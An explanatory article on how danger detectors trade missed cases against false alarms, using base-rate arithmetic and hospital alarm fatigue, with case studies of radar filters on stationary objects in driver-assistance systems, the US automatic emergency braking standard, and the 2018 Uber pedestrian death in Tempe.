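# Filters and learned base rates that hide rare but deadly cases

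## Why detectors are built to ignore most of what they see

A danger detector sorts inputs into those that call for action and those that do not. The inputs might be radar echoes, heart rhythms, emergency calls or messages to a chatbot, and the detector might be a machine, a trained person or both. Harmless inputs often outnumber dangerous ones by thousands to one, so much of the work of building a usable detector goes into preventing false alarms. Designers usually do this by having the detector treat ordinary-looking inputs as harmless, which means it can miss dangerous inputs that look ordinary.

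Detectors ignore most of what they see in two main ways. A hard filter is a rule, written by designers, that discards, delays or silences a class of inputs or warnings regardless of other evidence. A learned base rate is a tendency, acquired from training data, to judge an input harmless because most similar inputs were. There are usually good reasons for both, starting with arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of rare danger

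Suppose one input in 100,000 is dangerous. This is the base rate, or prior, which is the chance that an input is dangerous before anyone knows anything about it. Among 10 million inputs, about 100 will be dangerous. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of the dangerous inputs (its sensitivity) and raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
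| Alarm | 99 | 99,999 | 100,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,902 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The single dangerous input in the bottom left is a miss, or false negative. The 99,999 harmless inputs that set off the alarm are false alarms, or false positives. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Better sensitivity would hardly raise that share, since the detector misses only one dangerous input. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

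When intrusions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a detector's alarms false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which show signs of a break-in. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put the false-alarm rate of most detectors of this kind at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000.

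Published results often leave out the share of alarms that are correct, which is the figure that matters most to whoever answers them. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the main validation studies of tools that flag defendants as likely to turn violent report how well the scores rank people, but rarely what share of the flags are correct.

Most detectors produce a score, and the system acts when that score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but lets more dangers through. Axelsson describes a detector that labels anything with a big red nose a clown, so it finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. Checking the 100,098 alarms in the table at two minutes each would take one person well over a year of full-time work and turn up 99 real cases. So designers raise the threshold, require a signal to persist before it counts, or switch off whole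 categories of alarm.

### Why accuracy rewards silence

A detector that never raises an alarm is useless, yet it classifies 9,999,900 of the 10 million inputs correctly. That makes it 99.999% accurate, compared with 99% for the detector in the table.

In 1884, meteorologists learned that a forecaster could be right more often by never predicting a tornado than by trying to predict them. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had published the results of an experimental programme of tornado forecasts that year, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the figures. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. But that would have missed all 51 tornadoes, while Finley correctly forecast 28 of them, with 72 false alarms. The logician C. S. Peirce soon proposed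 a better score, equal to the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Finley scores 0.52 on it, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero.

Accuracy misleads here because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and many learning algorithms make the same assumption. Ling and Sheng (2008) observe in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that if accuracy is the goal and the training data resemble the cases the detector will face, calling everything harmless is often the correct answer.

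Daily experience misleads in the same way. In the table, the detector's silence is wrong once in almost 9.9 million inputs. Even an unplugged detector's silence would be right 99.999% of the time. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse and saw no cause for concern in it. There is some cause for concern when the rare danger is deadly, because people who watch a quiet system can go for years without any sign of whether it would catch that danger.

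### What a miss is worth

The remedy is to put a price on each kind of error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the rule for doing so. Let p be the probability that an input is dangerous, given all the evidence. Acting on it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Ignoring it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting is the cheaper choice when

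p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which standard learning algorithms use implicitly. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000. So it can be right to act on a danger that is probably not there. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

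In the worked example, the odds of danger start at 1 to 99,999, and the rule is to act once they reach 1 to 10,000, so the evidence only has to raise them about tenfold. An alarm from the detector raises them 99-fold, so it is worth responding to every alarm even though 999 in 1,000 are false. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, misses add up to a million units when there is no detector. Using the detector and responding to every alarm reduces the total loss to about 110,000 units.

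The result depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were only 1,000 times as bad, ignoring the alarms would be very slightly better than acting on them. Every threshold implies such a ratio, so the designer chooses one even without writing it down.

### When people stop listening

People who hear too many false alarms stop responding to the real ones. The rule leaves out this cumulative harm because it counts each false alarm separately and gives each one a fixed weight.

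The clearest evidence comes from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units for 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million, including 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Trained nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. The paper also describes a 2010 death at a well-known medical centre, where monitors had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate but no one working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. In one survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

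The effect is less certain among the general public. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false tornado warnings was one standard deviation higher, but deaths are only indirect evidence of how people responded. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), which asked households within a month of each event what they had done, found that a county's false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found no such link. The case for alarm fatigue is strongest where alarms are constant, as they are for a nurse who hears hundreds in a shift, and a household that gets a few tornado warnings a year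 is in a very different position.

In the worked example, if staff respond to only one alarm in ten but every alarm still interrupts them, they catch about ten dangers instead of 99. The detector is then slightly worse overall than having none.

Suppressing alarms can therefore save lives. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a cardiac and transplant unit that switched off its monitors' alarms for pauses, missed beats, atrial fibrillation and several patterns of extra heartbeat, among others. Each change is a hard filter. There can also be a strong case for taking some patients off monitoring altogether. In a trial described in *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring*, heart monitoring changed the treatment of 0.2% of low-risk patients admitted with chest pain and produced an average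 of 4.7 alarms an hour.

### Low odds and zero odds

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how a hard filter differs from a learned base rate. Its simplest form, which *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) uses to explain medical tests, works with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. For an alarm in the worked example, it is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. Overcoming low prior odds takes a lot of evidence, but it can be done. One alarm moves the odds of danger from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. A second alarm of the same quality, from an independent source, brings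 them to about 1 in 10, and a third raises them to nearly 10 to 1. The sources need to be independent because two programs reading the same blurred image will tend to make the same mistake.

If the prior odds are zero, no evidence can raise them, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. A hard filter has the same effect because it removes the input, or the warning, before a person or system can weigh the rest of the evidence.

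Finley's own field got such a filter. According to NOAA's *Our Stories*, the Army Signal Service banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts because its observing network was limited and it feared mass panic. The Weather Bureau inherited the ban, which lasted for decades and applied however alarming the weather map was. Nautilus quotes an argument from the period that predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. This argument applies the cost rule, and Finley's results allow a rough check on it. He had 28 hits and 72 false alarms. Assuming a correct forecast averts the harm, his forecasts were worth issuing if a missed tornado did more than about 2.6 times the damage of a needless scare. The ban might have been defensible when the country had few weather stations and no quick way to reach a farmhouse, but it became harder to defend as forecasting improved.

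The two forms overlap in practice. A model trained on almost no dangerous examples of some kind may score them so low that no realistic evidence will lift them over the threshold. A filter that only delays an alarm will let a long-lasting signal through. The practical test is whether any evidence the system could receive would change what it does.

### What counts as a blind spot

A detector with 99% sensitivity misses one dangerous case in 100. If the misses fall at random, that may be the best anyone can do. But suppose 1,000 dangerous cases include ten of a single kind, and the detector misses exactly those ten. Its overall sensitivity is still 99%, but its sensitivity to that kind is zero.

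*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a set of images that a person could describe in words and on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest. The description matters because any set of images chosen for being misclassified will have a high error rate, even if the images have nothing else in common.

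Filters and learned base rates create blind spots when a dangerous case shares the feature the system uses to dismiss harmless ones. Other failures can look the same to an observer, but they need different remedies.

A broken sensor delivers no signal or a false one, and engineers can often build in a check for this. The monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, for example, suspend the detection of abnormal heart rhythms during persistent electrical noise and sound a continuous foghorn tone to alert staff. In a blind spot, the signal arrives intact but the system ignores it, so there is no fault for a check to detect.

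A wholly unfamiliar input belongs to a class absent from the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that allow for such classes, and ideally label them "unknown", from models that give no sign that a class is missing. Flagging inputs that look unlike the training data can help with this problem, but it does little for a blind spot, where the input looks very much like thousands of earlier inputs that were all harmless.

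A detector's blind spot can cause a miss even when no one is trying to exploit it. In deliberate evasion, an opponent shapes the input or picks the moment to get past the detector. Axelsson mentions the old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when false alarms have made the guards lax. But a radar filter that discards stationary objects can also hide a fire truck that is parked in a traffic lane for unrelated reasons.

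### Why the filter usually looks right

Extending the worked example slightly shows why sensible people install these filters. Suppose that 90% of harmless inputs share some feature, that only one dangerous input in 100 has it, and that the detector otherwise performs equally well on inputs with and without it. A rule that discards everything with the feature cuts false alarms from about 100,000 to about 10,000 and adds roughly one miss. If one miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the rule prevents about nine times as much harm as it causes. It also helps staff keep trusting the alarm, so leaving it out would be a mistake.

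However, the calculation depends on estimates of how many dangerous cases carry the feature and how bad a miss is. The saving disappears if the share of dangerous cases with the feature rises from one in 100 to about nine in 100, or if a miss turns out to be about 90,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Either can happen when someone moves a detector to new roads, patients or users, and the filter's output won't show it because the filter discards the cases that would reveal the change.

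The calculation doesn't show that the rule has to be absolute, either. Among inputs with the feature, the odds of danger are about 1 in 9 million. One alarm raises them to about 1 in 91,000, still well below the 1 in 10,000 at which action is worthwhile, so the system should stay silent. A second, independent alarm raises them to about 1 in 900, and the system should then act. A detector that gave such inputs a low prior would act at that point, but one with the hard filter would have discarded the input before the second alarm could count.

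## Driver-assistance radar and stopped vehicles

Many modern cars use radar to keep their distance from the traffic ahead and to brake when a collision is imminent. The radar detects stopped trucks, but it also detects bridges, sign gantries and guard rails. For years, many manufacturers therefore programmed their cars to ignore most stationary objects. This prevented a lot of needless braking, but it left some cars poorly equipped to react to a vehicle stopped in their lane.

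### How radar measures closing speed

A car's radar transmits chirps, which are short bursts of radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the echoes yield distance and speed. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies grows with the distance to the object.

To measure speed, the radar compares the echoes of successive chirps. If an object is getting closer, each echo travels a slightly shorter path than the last and arrives at a slightly different point in its wave cycle. The rate of this shift is the Doppler frequency, f_D, and the closing speed is

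v = λ × f_D / 2,

where λ is the wavelength. The division by two reflects the fact that the wave travels out and back. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is about 3.9 millimetres, so an object closing at 30 metres per second (67 mph) gives a Doppler frequency of about 15,400 cycles per second.

This is speed relative to the radar, along the line of sight. When the car itself is moving, stationary objects produce a Doppler signal too. *RadarTrack* (2025) gives the relation, in which θ is the angle between the car's direction of travel and the object:

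v_closing = v_car × cos θ.

For anything straight ahead, the cosine is 1. At 30 metres per second, the car therefore closes on a fire truck stopped in its lane, an overhead sign and the bridge beyond it at the same 30 metres per second. It closes on a car travelling ahead at 25 metres per second at only 5 metres per second, which makes that car easy to pick out. The Doppler signal therefore shows that an object is stationary, but not whether it is in the car's path.

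Height would distinguish a stopped car from an overhead sign, but most radars measure it badly. Their small vertical opening angle makes it hard to tell whether a car could pass under an object (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*). For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a sign 150 metres away and 5 metres above the radar is less than two degrees above the horizontal, and the distance to it shrinks at 29.98 metres per second, compared with 30 for a stopped car directly ahead. At 50 metres the angle is almost six degrees, which is much easier to detect, but the car needs roughly 65 metres to stop even under hard braking. On hilly roads, a bridge over a dip can also be directly in front of the radar until the car starts to descend.

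### Why many systems discounted stationary objects

Almost all stationary objects on or beside a highway are harmless, so a car that braked for every stationary echo would be undriveable. Even systems that react selectively sometimes brake needlessly. The US company comma.ai, which sells driver-assistance kits, searched its driving data for automatic emergency braking in which the driver did not intervene. Scholtes and Eckstein report that overhead structures caused two of the ten events it found. A plastic container and a metal plate on the road also triggered needless braking.

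Scholtes and Eckstein write that radar detects stationary objects well, contrary to common belief, but that the software often ignores the detections to avoid false braking, especially when the radar has not previously tracked the object in motion. The system can therefore keep reacting to a car that it tracked as it slowed to a halt, but it may ignore a truck that stopped before coming into view, whose echo is much like that of a sign.

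NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found that Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic, not to respond to any stationary object when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more. Ford did this because of the risk of false detections at long distances. This is a hard filter, so the cruise control doesn't respond even if a stationary object returns a very strong echo. The speed threshold makes sense because a faster car has to start braking from further away, where a truck and a bridge are hardest to tell apart. But the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so the filter applies at the speeds where missing a stopped vehicle does the most harm.

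NHTSA was investigating BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, after two fatal crashes. Both happened at night, when cars travelling at over 70 mph hit stationary vehicles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Orders Engineering Analysis Of Ford BlueCruise After Crashes*. Three people died and neither driver tried to brake, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It is harder to establish how much the filter contributed, because NHTSA also found that poor light can limit the system's performance.

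Designs differ, and many cars brake for stopped vehicles. When NHTSA tested Tesla's system after a fatal crash in 2016, the system avoided a collision in most rear-end scenarios, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018). Volvo's cruise control, by contrast, could not detect slow or stationary vehicles, according to its manual. By 2021, all the test programmes that Scholtes and Eckstein reviewed included a stationary vehicle, and the results suggested that systems still had trouble at higher speeds.

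Designers can also try to separate dangerous stationary objects from harmless ones. *DeepHybrid* (2022) describes a neural network that classifies radar echoes, with the aim that a vehicle brakes for a parked car and ignores a drinks can. The paper's test-track recordings cover eight types of parked car, drinks cans, and pieces of metal low enough to drive over.

Some radar systems still suppress echoes from stationary objects because their goal is to detect moving ones. The system that Fang and colleagues built in 2026 estimates the car's own speed, predicts which Doppler frequencies stationary objects will produce, and suppresses those echoes before its detector runs. This removes the echoes of parked vehicles along with those of buildings. The method suits the detection of moving road users, but a car using it would need another way to detect a stopped truck.

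### Tesla's whitelist

Tesla tried to replace the general rule with a more specific one. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (September 2016) announced that radar, until then a supplement to the camera, could become a primary sensor that could start braking without the camera's confirmation. Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology* reprinted it in full. Tesla identified false alarms as the big problem. The concave bottom of a discarded soda can reflects radar so strongly that it can look like a large obstacle, and an overhead sign on a rise in the road often appears to be in the car's path.

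Tesla planned new software that would extract six times as many objects from the same radar. The software would combine snapshots taken every tenth of a second to work out which objects were real and whether the car was likely to hit them. Tesla would use its customers' driving to identify signs and bridges that cars could safely pass. At first, cars would record the positions of stationary objects without acting on them. Each car would compare when it would have braked with what its driver did, and upload the result. This was an early use of shadow mode, in which a detector runs without being allowed to act. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would whitelist that object at that location.

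A whitelist of this kind is much better than ignoring everything that stands still. It lowers the estimated danger only at places where drivers have safely passed an object, so a fire truck on an empty stretch of road should still count as a hazard. A truck stopped beneath a whitelisted bridge is harder to identify. Earlier safe drives don't show whether the lane is clear now, and the truck's echo comes from almost the same place as the bridge's. Tesla did not explain how the car would tell the two apart.

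The braking plan was cautious. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the car would start to brake gently for objects that only the radar had detected. The force would increase with the system's confidence and reach full strength at about 99.99% certainty of a collision. Under Elkan's rule, waiting for 99.99% certainty before braking fully is the better policy only if a needless full stop is about 10,000 times as bad as failing to make a necessary one.

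Taken literally, that is the reverse of what most people would choose. One defence is that the car would already be braking at lower levels of confidence, so the threshold governs only the last increase in force. Another is that Tesla was also relying on the driver as a backstop, and a miss does far less harm if an attentive person is about to brake anyway. The safety of a high threshold therefore depends on how attentive the driver is.

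### The Culver City crash

A crash on Interstate 405 in California on 22 January 2018 shows what can happen when the driver is not paying attention. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) describes it almost second by second. A fire truck attending an earlier accident stood diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights flashing. A 2014 Tesla Model S approached in heavy traffic, with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering.

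| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 to 8 seconds | The Tesla followed a vehicle and sped up from 9 to 18 mph |
| 7 to 4 seconds | It followed a second, larger vehicle at 21 mph |
| 4 to 3 seconds | The larger vehicle moved right to go around the fire truck |
| From then on | With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 seconds | The system detected a stationary object and sounded a warning |
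| Impact | The Tesla hit the truck at 30.9 mph |

The automatic emergency brakes did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered. No one was in the fire truck, and the driver reported no injuries.

The Tesla had enough room to stop when the larger vehicle moved aside. Based on the recorded speeds, the truck was then about 35 metres away or more, and a car braking hard from 21 mph stops in about 7 metres. When the warning came, the Tesla was only 6 or 7 metres from the truck and moving faster than 21 mph. So the problem was that the system did not recognise the obstacle in time.

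The reason for this is less certain. The manoeuvre, which engineers call a cut-out, is hard for any system because it reveals the stationary vehicle so late. The fire truck had also been standing still for as long as the Tesla could have detected it, so the car had no record of it moving, which often keeps a vehicle from being discounted. But the NTSB did not identify a radar filter as the cause, and investigators had no camera data.

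Tesla told the NTSB that the emergency brakes came on only if the radar and the camera agreed, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. A fire truck parked diagonally may well count as such a shape. Under a rule that requires agreement, even strong evidence from one sensor can't trigger braking if the other detects nothing. Suppose each sensor catches 90% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms from one in 100 harmless objects to one in 10,000, but it also cuts the share of real obstacles detected from 90% to 81%.

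Driver supervision had failed well before the lane change. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the journey but detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. It gave no warning in that final period because, in slow traffic, it allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel. The driver, who had coffee and a bagel with him, said he never saw the fire truck. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his inattention and overreliance on the system, an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system contrary to Tesla's guidance.

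Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph and after the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane. But this crash began at 21 mph, and the driver told investigators that he had not read the manual.

### Missed obstacles and phantom braking

Crashes with emergency vehicles led NHTSA to examine Tesla's Autopilot as a whole. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. Among the remaining 467 crashes, the Tesla left a slippery road in 145, left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering in 111, and hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path with its front end in 211.

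Those 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) also reports 49 injuries, but its table counts injuries only for crashes up to August 2022. The group includes crashes that did not involve stopped vehicles, such as one in which a car hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of them and less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable braking records, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

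NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on driver attention did not suit a system that did so much of the driving. Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings, and NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's conclusion about driver attention did not establish that a radar filter had caused the crashes. A filter may not explain all of them, because the pattern appeared across every Tesla model and hardware version, and Tesla had begun moving to cameras alone in mid-2021.

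NHTSA's *PE22002 Close Resume* (2026) covers a separate investigation into false alarms, or "phantom braking", in which a car on cruise control or Autopilot suddenly slows for no visible reason. The agency counted about 25,900 reports and found no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. It often happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the data matched Tesla's change from combined radar and camera to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026.

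NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard, while noting that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

| | Autopilot crashes (EA22002) | Phantom braking (PE22002) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | 2.03 million, model years 2012–2023 | 695,000, model years 2021–2022 |
| Cases | 211 frontal crashes | About 25,900 reports |
| How a case entered the count | The car crashed | The car slowed unexpectedly and someone reported it |
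| Deaths | 14 | None |

Phantom braking was reported once for every 27 cars but led to no known crashes, which suggests that mild false braking is far less dangerous than failing to brake for an obstacle such as a truck.

But the two investigations are not a controlled comparison, because they covered different cars and different periods. The first started from crashes, so it leaves out every occasion when the system missed an obstacle and the driver braked in time. The second relied mostly on complaints, so it leaves out false braking that no one reported. Crash counts are also incomplete. Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to police. Ford learned of one of the fatal BlueCruise crashes from social media two weeks later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash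 Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Comparing the harm from the two kinds of error would require counting both per mile in the same cars and recording the harm that followed each.

The phantom-braking figures don't show that all false braking is safe, because they exclude automatic emergency braking, a separate system that can brake much harder. NHTSA opened an investigation into needless emergency braking in January 2025, and its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 106 complaints. Drivers who stop trusting the system may also switch it off and lose its protection.

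### The comma.ai investigation

Removing the radar removes any filter on its echoes, but a camera-based system can also have a blind spot. In September 2026, NHTSA opened investigation PE26007 into comma.ai's kits, which owners fit to ordinary cars, and into openpilot, the open-source software that runs on them. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that five cars using the system hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured a total of 11 others. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices.

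Openpilot works mainly from camera images, which a neural network interprets. Unlike radar, a camera does not measure speed directly. Fang and colleagues point out that camera-based systems typically infer motion from changes between frames, which can fail when something blocks the view. The vehicle ahead on a highway is nearly always moving, so a network trained on ordinary driving could learn to predict movement and be slow to recognise a stopped vehicle. This learned base rate would have a similar effect to Ford's rule, but no engineer would have written it down, and no manual could state the speed at which it takes effect.

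This is a hypothesis, and the investigation has not determined a cause. NHTSA says openpilot may not have "adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles", which leaves other explanations open. The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) that openpilot deliberately limits how hard it can brake. A car could therefore recognise a stopped vehicle correctly and still hit it. comma.ai also warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect how well the cruise control performs.

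Some of the cars may have been running modified software. In February 2026 in Louisiana, a Toyota RAV4 struck an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its lights on, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seat. The Toyota appears to have been using FrogPilot, a third-party version of openpilot. If so, testing the official software might not reproduce the failure.

### What the US standard tests

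Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles and tests for both missed obstacles and false alarms. Both tests are needed because a car that brakes for everything would pass the first, and a car that never brakes would pass the second. The full procedure is in the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

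In the stopped-vehicle test, a car approaches a stationary dummy vehicle from behind and must not touch it. The speeds range from 10 to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver brakes moderately after the warning. In two false-activation tests, the car travels at 80 km/h, either over a 2.4-by-3.7-metre steel trench plate of the kind that covers roadworks or between two parked dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, any braking the system adds to the driver's must stay below 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

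Together these tests rule out the crudest designs. A system that discards all stationary echoes and has no other sensor to compensate would hit the dummy vehicle, and one that brakes for any large piece of metal would fail the plate test. But two false-activation scenarios cannot show how often a car will brake needlessly over thousands of miles of real driving, so a model could pass both and still generate thousands of complaints.

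The stopped-vehicle test is also an easy version of the problem. The dummy faces forwards in the centre of a straight lane, in dry weather and daylight, and the car has a clear view of it from five seconds away. No test uses a diagonal fire truck, a side-on trailer or a vehicle ahead that swerves at the last moment, so the standard does not cover the unusual shape, unusual angle and late view that combined in the Culver City crash. The fatal Ford crashes happened in the dark at over 70 mph, but the stopped-vehicle tests end at 62 mph, the speed at which Ford's filter began. The standard requires emergency braking to operate at up to 90 mph, but no test checks how well it works near that limit.

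The rules also keep overhead signs, bridges and gantries out of the test area. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it omits the objects that led engineers to discount stationary echoes. A car could pass every test and still brake for bridges, or avoid braking for bridges by ignoring a truck stopped under one. A better test would have the car approach the same bridge twice, once with the lane empty and once with a truck stopped under the bridge.

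The standard's future is unsettled. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year, while the head of the main carmakers' association said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The association challenged the standard in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025, and that in March 2026 the Department of Transportation said it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years. As of August 2026, the standard still required most new light vehicles to comply from 1 September 2029.

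## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) calls this the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

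A radar filter can make a car ignore a stopped truck altogether, but Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her, with no sensor fault. It did not brake for her because its designers had built in several assumptions about how people move and when a car should brake. Most were defensible individually, but together they left the car no time to react.

### The last six seconds

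Uber's system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that label, such as travelling along a lane, and from the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car would slow down or steer away.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the system recorded. Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling at about 45 mph.

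| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
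| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

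### Where the system expected her to go

The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it did not consider that someone in the middle of a block might intend to cross. There is some logic to this, since most people beside a road are not about to step into it, and a car that slowed for all of them would make little progress. The system could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed and direction, but only while it continuously labelled that person a pedestrian.

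The assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks fits pedestrians in general much better than it fits those killed by cars. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. Uber's own operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included such encounters. Macrae calls this failure to act on what testing had already shown "insensitivity to experience".

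It is less clear how directly this assumption affected the crash, because the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributes this to the system's inability to recognise pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. One passage of the NTSB report also links the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk. The report's analysis, however, is that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them a goal of crossing there. If so, the system never applied its rule for pedestrians to Herzberg, and its unstable labelling was the more important failure.

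When the system could not identify an object, it labelled it "other" and had no typical goal to assign to it. It therefore treated the object's current position as fixed and ignored the object unless it was directly in the car's path. This works well for a bin or a traffic cone, but it meant that the system did not treat a person crossing the road as a hazard until she reached the car's lane.

The assumption also produced a dangerous plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in its lane, the system planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. Her movement made the plan impossible within 0.3 seconds.

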